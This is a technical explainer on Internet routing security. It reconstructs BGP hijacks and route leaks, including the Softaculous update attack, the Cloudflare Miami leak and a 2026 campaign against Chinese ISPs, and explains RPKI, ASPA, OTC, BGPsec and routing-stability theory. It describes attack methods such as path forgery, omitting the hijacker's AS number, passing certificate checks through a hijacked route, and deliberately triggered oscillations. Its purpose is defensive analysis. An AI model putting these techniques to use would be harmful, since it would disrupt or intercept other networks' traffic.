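It is unclear why Hetzner's ROA was so loose. In the message that Chariton replied to, sent two days before the attack, RIPE NCC engineer Tim Bruijnzeels explains that the registry's dashboard sets the maximum length equal to the prefix length unless the user changes it. If the dashboard already worked that way when Hetzner made its ROA, someone at Hetzner must have chosen a maximum length of 24, perhaps so that the company could announce smaller blocks at short notice.

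### From a false route to a malicious update

The route spread widely but erratically. At 21:00, Softaculous counted it in 271 of the 368 networks that feed RIPE's collectors, and ten minutes later in only one. During the first wave, until the next morning, little more than a third of the company's ten-minute snapshots showed the route in more than 200 networks. The count never exceeded 272, whereas Hetzner's own /24 later reached 363. Madory attributes the shortfall to other kinds of route filter. But Softaculous found that all 368 networks carried the false route at some point, so part of the shortfall must have another cause. The most likely cause is that routers temporarily suppress a route that keeps changing.

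Besides diverting the traffic, the attacker needed a valid certificate, because software that connects to a website over TLS, the standard encryption protocol, gives a warning if the server has no certificate for the site's name. The attacker obtained a genuine certificate covering 26 Softaculous names from Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a name by connecting to the server at that name, and its connection followed the hijacked route to the attacker's machine.

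Let's Encrypt guards against this by testing from several parts of the Internet and issuing a certificate only if enough of the tests agree, so a hijack that reaches only one region should fail. Madory argues that this one succeeded because the false /24 had no competing announcement anywhere, which let the attacker control the answers in enough places. Everywan says more cautiously that Softaculous' account does not explain how the attacker passed the test. Madory's explanation is the likely one, given how widely the route spread. Madory also notes that attackers exploited the same dependence in 2022 against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange.

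Virtualizor's updater did not verify a signature on the packages it downloaded, so a server that requested an update while its traffic was diverted could install whatever the attacker sent. Softaculous believes that this happened to "a handful of servers". It can't produce a complete list because the requests went to the attacker and never appeared in its logs. *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, says that the hosting company AlbaHost found signs of compromise on five of the 34 Virtualizor machines it checked. On those five machines, the malicious code ran with full administrator rights and installed a login key for the attackers.

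The routers accepted the route based on a number that the attacker had typed. The certificate authority relied on that route when it issued the certificate, and the updater relied on the certificate. A signature on the package itself, checked against a key already stored on the customer's server, would have exposed the fake update whatever route the data took. Softaculous now plans to sign its packages.

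### Would a stricter ROA have stopped it?

If the maximum length had been 16, the false /24 would have been invalid and could have spread only among networks that do not reject invalid routes. To get a valid route, the attacker would have had to forge an announcement for the whole /16 and compete with Hetzner's own.

Herdes (2026), a network engineer at the Internet company Cloudflare, judged that this would have made the hijack "much less effective". In a reply, Chariton listed the attacker's disadvantages. The false path would be at least one network longer, and Hetzner's route would probably have the higher local preference. Hetzner's route would also be older, and some routers break ties by choosing the older route. The attacker would have to absorb traffic for 65,536 addresses instead of 256, perhaps more than its links could carry. Enough customers would lose service that people would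 notice. Chariton was almost certain that Let's Encrypt would then have refused the certificate, and Madory also expects its tests would have detected the fraud.

The events of 29 August give these predictions some support. Hetzner began announcing the /24 itself at 08:44, after repeated complaints from Softaculous. In the 08:40 snapshot, 211 of the networks feeding RIPE's collectors were sending traffic to the attacker. At 08:50 there were 13, and at 09:00 there were none. Almost all of these networks stopped using the forged route once a genuine route of equal size existed, but the attacker may also have withdrawn the forged route at about that time, so Hetzner's announcement may not account for the whole drop. Hetzner withdrew its /24 that afternoon. The false route returned at 19:55, and about 270 networks again sent traffic to the attacker until Hetzner resumed announcing the /24 the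 next morning.

Hetzner's /24 was valid only because the ROA's maximum length was 24. Under the stricter setting, networks that reject invalid routes would have dropped it. Hetzner could have signed a new ROA for the /24, but Gilad and colleagues warn that new ROAs reach other networks much more slowly than BGP announcements do. The new ROA would also have made the attacker's /24 valid, since both routes claimed AS24940 as their origin. Gilad and colleagues still recommend minimal ROAs because they offer the best protection against the attack's immediate impact, which makes an emergency route less likely to be needed. Everywan agrees, provided that someone is available to reissue the ROA at any hour.

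Some holders can't keep to a minimal ROA, such as a company that hires a specialist network to absorb denial-of-service attacks. When an attack begins, the specialist announces the company's addresses, filters out the attack traffic and returns the legitimate traffic. The company has to sign a ROA for the specialist in advance, but between attacks nobody announces the authorised block, so a hijacker can announce it with the specialist's number as the origin. Gilad and colleagues advise such a company to list the exact blocks that the specialist may need, because a generous maximum length would expose other blocks for no benefit.

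For most holders, though, the only drawback of a tight ROA is having to update it whenever the routes change. Amazon took on that work after a similar hijack in 2022, when an attacker took over addresses used by Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service hosted by Amazon. Amazon's ROAs then allowed any prefix length from /10 to /24. Madory criticised them at the time and reports that they now match Amazon's routes exactly.

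A ROA does not specify which customers should be sending a transit provider Hetzner's addresses. In *RTBH and RPKI* (2026), a discussion on the *routing-wg* list, James Bensley of the network operator Inter.link asked why Zet.net had accepted the route from a company that was not one of Hetzner's providers. Another participant checked the public lists in which NexonHost and Zet.net declare whose routes they carry. Hetzner had not been on either list in the previous month, which suggests that Zet.net was not filtering the routes NexonHost sent it. The news site Ars Technica had asked the provider for comment and received none.

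## Checking how far and along which path a route may travel

A ROA does not list the networks that a route passes through after its origin, so two different failures can pass origin validation. In a route leak, the path is true, but a network on it has passed the route to a neighbour that should not have received it. In a path forgery, someone has recorded a path that the announcement never took. An operator can prevent its own leaks on its own, but exposing a forgery requires information from someone other than the forger.

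### Types of leak

A network may pass a peer's or a provider's routes only to its customers, so it can break the convention in four ways. Sriram and colleagues number them:

| Type | The leaking network learned the route from | and passed it to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a provider | another provider |
| 2 | a peer | another peer |
| 3 | a provider | a peer |
| 4 | a peer | a provider |

Telekom Malaysia's leak of about 179,000 routes, which the carrier Level3 accepted and passed on, was a Type 1 leak. Two Type 4 leaks disrupted Google's services. PCCW accepted one from the Indonesian provider Moratel, and Airtel accepted the other from the Indian provider Hathway. Both carriers were also involved in the earlier hijacks.

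In Types 1 to 4 the origin stays the same, so ROV gives the leaked route the same label as the original. Sriram and colleagues add two types that a ROA can sometimes expose. In Type 5 the leaking network deletes the path and announces the block as its own, which makes the origin wrong. In Type 6 it leaks routes meant for internal use, often to small pieces of a larger block, and these are invalid if their prefixes are longer than the ROA's maximum length.

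Cloudflare's *ASPA* (2026) describes a route leak as a valley in the path, where the route goes down to a customer and back up to a provider. One such leak drew political attention in January 2026, around the time the United States captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela's state-run provider, CANTV (AS8048), had taken routes from one carrier, Sparkle, and passed them to another, V.tal GlobeNet. A security newsletter suggested that someone was collecting intelligence.

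Cloudflare thought carelessness was a more likely cause than espionage. CANTV had leaked routes eleven times since the start of December. It had also repeated its own network number many times in the leaked paths, which makes a path less attractive to other networks, whereas an eavesdropper would want to attract traffic. The addresses belonged to Dayco Telecom, which already bought service from CANTV. These facts make espionage less likely but don't rule it out.

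Dayco's position as CANTV's customer also explains why ordinary filters miss such leaks. A list of the address blocks CANTV may announce, like the one PCCW could have kept for Pakistan Telecom, would properly include Dayco's blocks. The list would let the leak through because it checks only addresses, and the only error was the direction in which the routes traveled.

### Cloudflare's 25 minutes in Miami

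Cloudflare caused a leak of its own less than three weeks later. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) includes the faulty configuration. A router in Miami had rules that exported a route only if it was both internal and on a list of address blocks used by Cloudflare's data centre in Bogotá. Miami no longer needed to announce those blocks, so Cloudflare used its automation system to delete the list from the rules.

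The only remaining condition was that a route be "internal", which in the router's software means any route learned from another router in the same network, wherever that network first got it. Routes that Cloudflare had received from its peers and carried across its own backbone therefore qualified. The deletion was meant to withdraw a few routes, but it allowed the router to advertise all the IPv6 routes that Cloudflare distributed internally.

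The automation system applied the change at 20:25 UTC. Engineers began to investigate at 20:40 and reversed it by hand at 20:50. Route collectors recorded paths such as this one in the meantime:

`64112 22850 174 3356 13335 32934`

The origin, AS32934, is Meta, which peers with Cloudflare (AS13335). Cloudflare passed Meta's route to Lumen (AS3356), one of its transit providers, and Lumen passed it on. Every AS number in the path is accurate. Herdes and Strickx classify the incident as a mixture of Types 3 and 4, but the routes they describe went from peers to other peers and to providers, which Sriram and colleagues define as Types 2 and 4.

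Traffic for other companies' networks now arrived in Miami. It congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta, which slowed some of its customers' traffic and caused some losses. The outside traffic fared worse because Cloudflare's routers have firewall filters that accept only traffic for its own services and customers. They discarded the rest, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak. Many leaks only send data on a detour, but here a sensible local precaution blocked the traffic of people who may have had no dealings with Cloudflare.

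Cloudflare corrected the automation and promised three further repairs. Its export rules will explicitly reject any route tagged as coming from a peer or a provider. Software will check proposed changes for empty or incorrect conditions. Engineers will get earlier warning when an automated change does harm. The explicit rejection seems the most valuable, because it still works when somebody gets another rule wrong, and Cloudflare had already suffered a very similar failure in 2020. But operators of neighbouring networks cannot inspect these repairs and have to trust that Cloudflare made them.

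### A campaign that stopped touching the origin

The path forgeries of 2026 were deliberate. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) uses public archives to reconstruct a campaign by two networks, AS402425 and AS198474. Between 10 June and 7 July they announced 13 blocks of 256 addresses each from the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, with their own numbers as the origin. The announcements came in bursts with a median length of 5.5 minutes. None of the 13 blocks had a ROA, so networks that checked origins had no grounds to reject them.

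On 19 July the method changed. A collector received this path for six large China Unicom blocks:

`852 41095 402425 4837`

AS4837 is China Unicom, the rightful origin. AS402425 had placed itself between China Unicom and the carrier IPTP (AS41095), as if it were one of China Unicom's providers. BGPKIT considers that link fabricated. These six blocks held about 1.44 million addresses, compared with 3,328 in the 13 blocks of the earlier phase. On 1 August, one snapshot contained 1,294 China Mobile blocks with forged paths. The number later settled at 225, dropped to 76, and fell to zero after 14 October.

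BGPKIT at first missed all of this because its analyst had searched the archives only for announcements with either network as the origin, and so concluded that the campaign ended on 7 July. A second search, for either network's number anywhere in a path, found the rest. The resulting count is still a minimum, because for the later phase it relies on one snapshot a day from one collector. Routing archives also don't record traffic, so they can't be used to measure how much data the forgeries diverted.

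The attackers may have changed method because false origins were getting harder to use. Kentik counted 2,336 authorisations under China's national registry on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July. Over the same period, the count for China Mobile's backbone rose from 100 to 20,761. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it is the only evidence for it.

They also kept changing carriers, so a single careful carrier would have stopped only what passed through it. IPTP carried the June bursts and the first forged path, networks at exchanges in Singapore carried a burst in July, six carriers took forged paths on 1 August, and Cogent carried forged paths from 18 August.

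### Marking routes that may only go down

The protection against leaks that takes the least effort is RFC 9234, a BGP extension that Azimov and colleagues published in 2022. The first of its two changes is that routers send each other their roles when they connect. A router can be a provider, customer or peer, and two further roles cover route servers, which relay routes between the members of an Internet exchange. If one router is set up as a customer and the other as a peer, they refuse the connection, so the operators discover the mismatch before it can cause a leak.

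The other change is a mark on the route called Only to Customer (OTC), which contains an AS number. Routers handle it by fixed rules:

- A network that sends an unmarked route to a customer or a peer adds its own number as the mark.
- A network that receives an unmarked route from a provider or a peer adds that neighbour's number.
- A network must not send a marked route to a provider or a peer.
- A network must reject a marked route that comes from a customer. It must also reject one that comes from a peer if the mark is any number except that peer's own.

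With these rules in force, Cloudflare's routers would have marked Meta's route with 32934 when it arrived, even if Meta had not adopted the standard. The Miami router would then not have sent the route to Lumen, despite the faulty export rule, because the standard forbids letting operators alter these steps. If Meta's routers had followed the standard but Cloudflare's had not, the route would have reached Lumen with Meta's mark, and Lumen could have recognised the leak.

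So an operator can prevent its own leaks without help, but to catch another operator's leak, it needs someone earlier in the path to have set the mark and every operator in between to have kept it. Under BGP's general rules, routers should pass along optional fields of this kind even if they don't understand them. Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang tested whether routers do this in *BGP Role model*. The researchers announced two test blocks with the mark attached from all of Cloudflare's connection points, then searched the public archives for copies without it. The mark was missing from 33.1% of the IPv4 paths and 17% of the IPv6 paths.

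Two very large carriers, Arelion and GTT, appeared in nearly all of those paths. Both confirmed that they had been removing the mark on purpose. They had started deleting fields they did not recognise because, in earlier incidents, a malformed field had passed through routers that ignored it and then broken BGP connections far away. Deleting them also disabled the protection the mark provides, although neither carrier objected to it. Arelion stopped soon after the researchers contacted it. GTT was still removing the mark in August 2026.

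Over three months, Herdes and colleagues saw only 67 of Cloudflare's thousands of neighbours setting the mark, and many of those were route servers or networks run by individuals. Juniper's routers support it and Cisco planned to add support in a coming release, but Arista, Nokia and Huawei did not offer it as of August. Operators also have to restart each BGP connection to switch roles on.

The mark is unsigned. Azimov and colleagues acknowledge that a network can delete it and then leak the route, so it protects against accidental leaks but does little to stop deliberate ones.

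### Checking a path pair by pair

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) adds signed evidence about who sells service to whom. The holder of an AS number signs a list of its transit providers and publishes it in RPKI, where other networks download it along with the ROAs. Cloudflare's London office, which has its own AS number, lists three providers. A carrier with no providers lists AS0, a reserved number that stands for "none". *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a router uses the lists.

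The university from earlier (AS64496) buys service from a regional provider (AS64497), which buys from an international carrier (AS64498). This example adds a second carrier (AS64500), which is a peer of the first, and a company (AS64501) that buys service from both carriers. All five have signed accurate lists, and the two carriers list AS0.

The second carrier receives the university's route from the first, with the path `64498 64497 64496`. Because the route comes from a peer, every step from the origin onward has to be a step from customer to provider. The router starts at the right:

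1. **64496 to 64497.** The university's list includes AS64497, so the step passes.
2. **64497 to 64498.** The regional provider's list includes AS64498, so the step passes.

There are no more pairs, and the path is valid.

Now the company makes a mistake. It has received the same route from the first carrier, and it passes the route up to the second. The second carrier sees `64501 64498 64497 64496`, and would normally prefer this route because it comes from a paying customer. The first two steps pass as before, and one more follows:

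3. **64498 to 64501.** The first carrier's list contains only AS0, so AS64501 is not its provider. The step fails.

One failed step makes the whole path invalid. The second carrier drops the leaked route and keeps the one from its peer.

Catching a leak depends on the list signed by the network whose route the leaker passed on. If the first carrier had signed nothing, step 3 would return no answer, the path would count as unknown, and a router would normally accept it. The university's list isn't needed, because step 3 would still fail without it and the carrier would still catch the leak. In the Miami case, the leaked route came from Meta, and Lumen could have rejected it if Meta had published a list without Cloudflare on it.

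Herdes and colleagues explain that a route from a provider gets a looser check because it may properly have climbed, crossed between two peers and come down again. The router checks the path from both ends. Suppose the company receives `64500 64498 64497 64496` from the second carrier. The path climbs from the origin to AS64498, and its descent to the company begins at AS64500. These two networks are adjacent, so the link between them can be a peer link, and the path is valid. If the second carrier had accepted the leak and passed it to another customer, the path would have been `64500 64501 64498 64497 64496`. The climb would again end at AS64498, but AS64501 would belong to neither the climb nor the descent, so the customer's router would reject the route.

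Carriers can also use the same lists to detect many forged paths. If a hijacker, AS64511, sends the second carrier the path `64511 64496`, its only step fails the check because the university doesn't list AS64511 as a provider. In the Softaculous attack, NexonHost sent Zet.net a path like this for Hetzner's addresses. Ipregistry points out that this check would have rejected it if Hetzner had published its providers. IPTP could have refused the route in July on the same grounds if China Unicom had published a list without AS402425. In both cases, the carrier would also have had to run the check.

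A hijacker can try to evade the university's list by inserting the university's real provider into the path, as in `64511 64497 64496`. The link between the university and AS64497 then passes the check, so the outcome depends on whether AS64497 has also signed a list. A network gets some protection from signing its own list, and more if its providers also sign.

### Leaving the forger out of the path

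Some forgeries get past ASPA even if every network has signed its list of providers. Cloudflare describes one in which a provider deceives its own customer. For example, the second carrier could invent a direct link to the university and send the company the path `64500 64496`. The company's router must allow one link between peers in a route from a provider, and it can't detect that this one is false because ASPA lists don't include peers. The company may then send its traffic along the false path because it is short.

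The forger, AS64511, can also get around the checks by leaving its own number out of the path. It connects to the second carrier, AS64500, and sends a path that consists only of `64496`. ROV finds the right origin, and ASPA has no pair of networks to compare. The carrier adds its own number and passes `64500 64496` to its customers, whose routers allow for one link between peers and accept it. Any of the carrier's peers that checked the path would reject it, because a route from a peer may only climb from customer to provider, and the university does not list AS64500 as a provider. The carrier and every customer that accepted the route would still be affected.

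Herdes, Walters and Zhang, in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, found this trick in hijacks that Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks online abuse, had reported. In April 2026 a collector recorded the following path for a block of 131,072 addresses belonging to the French operator Orange:

`48237 1299 199524 270118 17072 41128`

Taken literally, the path means that an unused Orange network number bought service from an Internet provider in Mexico, which bought it from a Mexican hosting company, which bought it from the hosting network Gcore (AS199524). Spamhaus found that the traffic actually went to a network connected to Gcore in Chicago and never passed through Mexico. Herdes and colleagues conclude that the hijacker made up everything to the right of Gcore's number and omitted its own number. A related forgery listed Cloudflare as the neighbour of an unused network number belonging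 to Charter, an American provider. Cloudflare could confirm that no such link existed, but few networks that received the path could have known this.

The remedy is a simple check. The router compares the AS number configured for each neighbour with the first one in every path the neighbour sends, and drops the route if they differ. Gcore appears not to have done this. The 2006 BGP standard makes the comparison optional, with the word "MAY". Route servers at exchanges are a legitimate exception because they usually relay routes without adding their own number.

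This check requires no signatures, registry or cooperation, but only the direct neighbour can perform it, because once Gcore has put its own number at the front, the path looks normal to everyone further along. An operator that skips the check therefore exposes other networks as well as itself. It may also be helping someone bill dishonestly. Herdes and colleagues give the example of a transit provider that charges by traffic and deletes its own number from a customer's route. The shorter path brings more of the customer's traffic through that provider, and the customer's other provider loses business.

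### Signing every step

In 2000, long before ASPA, Stephen Kent and colleagues published a more thorough design called Secure BGP (S-BGP), in which every network signs the routes it passes on. The IETF standardised BGPsec, a later design based on the same principle, in 2017.

Each signature covers the next recipient as well as the path so far. The university signs a statement that it is sending the route to AS64497. AS64497 adds a signature over that statement and the number of the next network, AS64498, and so on. A hijacker cannot claim to have received the route from the university, because it has no university signature with its own number in it. The carrier that invents a direct link to the university fails for the same reason. The hijacker that leaves itself out of the path also fails, because it would need the university's private key to sign in the university's name.

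Path signing does not address leaks, however. When the company AS64501 passes the first carrier's route up to the second, the first carrier did send it that route, and the company can truthfully sign that it is passing it on. The signatures prove which networks an announcement has passed through, but not whether it should have been sent to them. Azimov and colleagues also note that BGPsec protects only the path, so a network could still remove an OTC mark from a signed route.

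Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), which draws on an analysis by Antonio Prado for RIPE Labs, calls BGPsec "essentially undeployed" after nine years and attributes this to the burden of signing at every step. The June 2026 table had about a million routes, with an average of 4.7 entries in each path. By a rough calculation, a router that received all of those routes in signed form might have to check nearly five million signatures after a restart. Under ROV and ASPA, the cache checks signatures instead of the router.

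Cost is probably only part of the explanation, because operators buy expensive equipment when they benefit from it. Early adopters of path signing would benefit very little, since a single network that doesn't take part breaks the chain of signatures for every network beyond it. If half of all networks signed, scattered at random, a path through four networks would be fully signed only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Adopters that connect directly to one another would do better, but a network that signed alone would get nothing for its money.

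ASPA gives up some of that certainty to avoid the problem. A single list, checked by a single carrier, can already stop a leak or a forgery, even if every other network on the path ignores it. Registries have only recently made signing easy. RIPE NCC offered it in 2025, and ARIN, the registry for North America, offered it fully from January 2026. According to APNIC (2026), the number of networks with a signed list rose during 2025 from 87 to 556, about 0.5% of all networks. Ipregistry, citing Hurricane Electric's count, reports that 2,229 of 87,892 networks (2.54%) had one by 26 July 2026.

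That is fourfold growth in about seven months, from a very low base. Ipregistry also cites Prado's estimates that ASPA could reduce the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%, and that the OTC mark could suppress more than 98% of leaks that travel over several networks. Both estimates assume wide adoption. The 2.54% counts networks that have signed a list, but a list has no effect until another network uses it to reject routes. The specification for using lists this way was still a draft in August 2026. Once carriers start rejecting routes, an operator that forgets to list one of its providers could lose the traffic that comes through that provider.

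## Checking that sensible local rules work together

Operators can use ROAs, ASPA and path signatures to check individual announcements. But routing could fail even if every announcement passed every check, because the networks' preferences can conflict. In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), Griffin and Wilfong warned that policies that are reasonable for each network can produce unreasonable results when they interact, even without misconfiguration.

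### The stable paths problem

Some routing protocols look for the shortest path to each destination. Everyone measures distance in the same way, so a best answer exists. BGP operators rank routes by their own criteria and share no such measure. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, asked what BGP computes instead. Their model, the stable paths problem, has three ingredients:

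- a map of networks and the links between them, in which network 0 holds the destination
- for every other network, a list of permitted paths to 0, meaning those that its neighbours would announce and it would accept
- for every other network, a ranking of its permitted paths, with "no path" in last place

An assignment π gives each network *u* one path, π(*u*). The network's current choices are the permitted paths that it can form by putting itself in front of a path that a neighbour is using:

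choices(*u*) = { *u* followed by π(*v*), for each neighbour *v* } ∩ permitted(*u*)

The assignment is stable if every network has the highest-ranked of the paths available to it, given what its neighbours have chosen. Routers then keep their routes, and the BGP messages stop. A stable assignment need not be the best one for the Internet as a whole, or even for any single network. The University of Washington lecture slides *Stable Paths Problem* relate this kind of stability to the Nash equilibrium in game theory.

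### Three networks that never settle

Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to network 0. Each would rather send its traffic through a neighbour, and each accepts only two paths:

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 3 0 | 1 0 |
| 2 | 2 1 0 | 2 0 |
| 3 | 3 2 0 | 3 0 |

Suppose that all three begin with their direct links and then update one at a time.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
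|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All start on direct links | 1 0 | 2 0 | 3 0 |
| 1 | 1 sees that 3 goes direct, and switches | 1 3 0 | 2 0 | 3 0 |
| 2 | 3 sees that 2 goes direct, and switches | 1 3 0 | 2 0 | 3 2 0 |
| 3 | 1 has lost the path 3 0, and falls back | 1 0 | 2 0 | 3 2 0 |
| 4 | 2 sees that 1 goes direct, and switches | 1 0 | 2 1 0 | 3 2 0 |
| 5 | 3 has lost the path 2 0, and falls back | 1 0 | 2 1 0 | 3 0 |
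| 6 | 1 sees that 3 goes direct, and switches | 1 3 0 | 2 1 0 | 3 0 |
| 7 | 2 has lost the path 1 0, and falls back | 1 3 0 | 2 0 | 3 0 |

Step 7 returns the networks to their state after step 1, so the same six changes can repeat forever. Other timings can be worse. If all three networks switched at once, traffic for network 0 would circle from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 until the networks detected the loop and returned to their direct links.

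Changing the order of updates wouldn't help, because none of the eight possible combinations of choices is stable. In a stable assignment, network 1 would go direct exactly when 3 does not, because 1 takes the path through 3 whenever it is available. Likewise, 2 would go direct exactly when 1 does not, and 3 exactly when 2 does not. If 1 goes direct, then 2 does not, so 3 does, so 1 does not, which is a contradiction. If 1 does not go direct, then 2 does, so 3 does not, so 1 does, which is also a contradiction. Even a central planner who knew everything about the three networks couldn't find a stable assignment unless somebody changed a preference.

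When there are only two networks and each prefers to reach the destination through the other, two assignments are stable, because either network can go direct while the other goes through it. Griffin and colleagues call this arrangement DISAGREE. The outcome depends on whose message arrives first.

The operator of any one of these networks sees only a route that keeps changing. Griffin and Wilfong note that a failing router or network interface looks the same. Many routers can temporarily ignore a route that changes too often, but this only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion".

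### Why nobody can check every combination in advance

A registry could collect every network's policy and run a program to search for conflicts. The Route Arbiter Project built a policy language, registries and software tools for roughly this purpose. But many operators keep their policies private or publish only part of them.

Griffin and colleagues proved that even with complete information, deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed assignment, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Three networks with two permitted paths each have 2³ = 8 combinations, and a hundred have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

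The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a map of networks. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes a pair of networks in the DISAGREE arrangement, whose two stable states stand for true and false. Each clause becomes a group of networks that can settle only if at least one of the clause's three pairs is in a state that satisfies it. The map therefore has a stable assignment exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and computer scientists already knew that 3-SAT is NP-complete.

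This result concerns the worst case, and real policies may be much easier to analyse. But an analysis that found no problem could soon be out of date. Griffin and colleagues give an example that has exactly one stable assignment, but none after a single link fails.

They also identified a pattern, the dispute wheel, that must be present for these failures to occur. It is a ring of networks in which each network ranks a path through the next one at least as high as a path of its own. Networks 1, 3 and 2 form one. If a set of policies contains no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment and BGP always reaches it, and this remains true after any links fail. Some sets of policies that contain a wheel are also stable.

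Operators could rule out dispute wheels by always choosing the shortest path. Let dᵢ be the length of network i's own path and rᵢ the distance to the next network in the ring. To prefer the route through its neighbour, each network would need rᵢ + dᵢ₊₁ ≤ dᵢ. Adding these inequalities around the ring cancels the d terms and leaves r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ 0, which is impossible because every distance is positive. But a shortest-path rule would prevent operators from choosing routes by cost or contract, which is much of the reason they have policies.

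### The Gao–Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford looked for restrictions that would leave operators more freedom and let them keep their policies private. They proved that routing always settles if three conditions hold:

1. Every network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or a provider.
2. Every network follows the export convention, announcing routes from peers and providers only to customers.
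3. No chain from customer to provider leads back to the network where it began.

An operator may still rank its customer routes among themselves in any order, and may even prefer a provider's route to a peer's. Most operators already follow the first condition for financial reasons.

The proof goes through the networks in two passes. The first starts at the destination and moves from customers to providers, and the third condition guarantees that this order exists. When the pass reaches a network, all of its customers have already made their final choices or have no customer route to offer it. If the network has a customer route, it picks the best one and keeps it, because no route it later receives from a peer or provider can outrank it.

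The second pass covers the networks that have no customer route, working down from providers to customers. When the pass reaches a network, its providers have already made their final choices. Its peers can offer it only their customer routes, which became final in the first pass. The network can therefore make a final choice too.

Nobody has to make the networks update in this order. Routers update at unpredictable times, but each network settles at its first update after those earlier in the order have settled. The argument still holds when a network or link fails, because removing one cannot break any of the three conditions.

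Routing also settles quickly. In *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing*, Sami, Schapira and Zohar (2009) measured time in rounds, where every network updates and hears from all its neighbours in each round. They proved that the number of rounds needed cannot exceed roughly twice the length of the longest chain from customer to provider. They put that length at around five, which gives about ten rounds for an Internet of tens of thousands of networks, although in the worst case *n* networks need *n* rounds.

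These restrictions on each network guarantee that the combination will settle, which an operator cannot establish by verifying each network's claims. An operator can check the first two from its own configuration. The third concerns the whole Internet, but it is far easier to check than a full set of policies. Gao and Rexford proposed a registry that would hold only the relationship between each pair of neighbours. Searching it for a cycle takes time proportional to the number of networks and links. In 2001 there were at least 11,500 networks and 30,000 links. ASPA lists now make much of the same information public.

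A single network that breaks the conditions can cause an endless oscillation. Suppose network 0 buys service from 1, 2 and 3, network 3 also buys from 1 and 2, and network 1 also buys from 2. No chain of contracts leads back to its start. Networks 1 and 2 each prefer a route through one customer to a route through another, which the conditions allow. Only network 3 breaks a rule, by preferring a route through its provider, 2, to the direct route to its customer, 0. Gao and Rexford use an example of this kind, and it oscillates just as in the table above. If network 3 preferred its customer, it would always use the direct route to 0. Network 1 would then go through 3, network 2 would go direct, and the routes would stop changing.

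In 2001 Gao and Rexford thought that operators' ordinary commercial habits might explain why nobody had yet seen such an oscillation on the real Internet. But operators don't always follow those habits. Griffin and colleagues point out that some companies own several autonomous systems, and a rule that makes financial sense between rival companies may not make sense between two parts of the same company. More commonly, an exception starts with a customer's request.

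### A backup line that won't let go

Many networks buy service from two providers and want to use one of them only in an emergency. Some providers let the customer arrange this by labeling its route with a BGP community, which specifies how the provider should treat the route. The provider gives a route labeled "backup only" such a low local preference that it uses the route only when it has no alternative. The provider thus ranks a customer's route below routes from its own provider at the customer's request, which violates the first Gao–Rexford condition.

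*BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes what can happen next. A company has a main provider and a backup provider. The backup provider buys service from a carrier that peers with the main provider. The table shows the route each of these three networks uses to reach the company.

| Stage | Main provider | Carrier | Backup provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | Main line | Through the main provider | Through the carrier |
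| Main line down | Through the carrier | Through the backup provider | Backup line |
| Main line repaired | Main line | Through the backup provider | Backup line |

The first two rows show what the company wanted. After the repair, the main provider announces its route to the carrier again. But the carrier keeps using the route through the backup provider, because the backup provider is its customer and it prefers customer routes. It therefore doesn't announce the restored route to the backup provider, which keeps using the backup line because it has no other route. Traffic from the carrier still arrives over a line that the company may have bought only for emergencies, even though every link is working and every network is following its settings.

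Griffin and Huston call this a BGP wedgie, a stable routing state that nobody intended. To get out of it, the company has to break its connection to the backup provider while that connection is carrying traffic.

Some wedgies are harder to undo. In another of their examples, the company divides its incoming traffic between two providers, and each line is the main one for half of its addresses and the backup for the rest. The wedgie begins when a link between two distant carriers resets, so the company may not know that anything happened. Resetting any single connection won't restore the intended routes. The company has to withdraw its backup routes from both providers, wait for other networks to find the alternatives, and then announce the backup routes again, without knowing in advance how long to wait.

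With two backup providers, resetting the connection that carries the traffic may only move the traffic to the other, so the company has to reset both at once, even though one appears idle. In these examples the company could fix the problem if it knew how, but the cause lies in the policies of networks it may have no contract with. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single administrator has enough local information to identify the cause or work out the repair.

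Configurations that can produce a wedgie can also oscillate indefinitely. Sami and colleagues proved that if a set of policies has two stable states, some sequence of updates can keep it from ever reaching either. Such a sequence may be unlikely, but no operator can rule it out while both states exist.

### Starting an oscillation on purpose

*BGP Vortex* (Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use similar labels to build the three-network example out of real carriers. The attacker takes the place of network 0 and needs three large carriers that peer with one another. It sends each of them a genuine announcement for its own addresses with two requests attached. One makes the carrier prefer routes from its peers to this one. The other stops the carrier from announcing the route to a chosen peer, so the attacker can arrange for each carrier to receive the route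 from only one of the others. RPKI and BGPsec cannot prevent this, because all the announcements are legitimate.

According to Stöger (2026), in *BGP Vortex*, a summary for the Internet Society, 21 of the 30 largest networks accept both requests. The researchers estimated that triggering every possible vortex at once could affect up to 96% of networks, and that the typical network would receive 5,200 to 32,000 route announcements per second. In their laboratory, a single vortex delayed the spread of other routes by up to 40 seconds.

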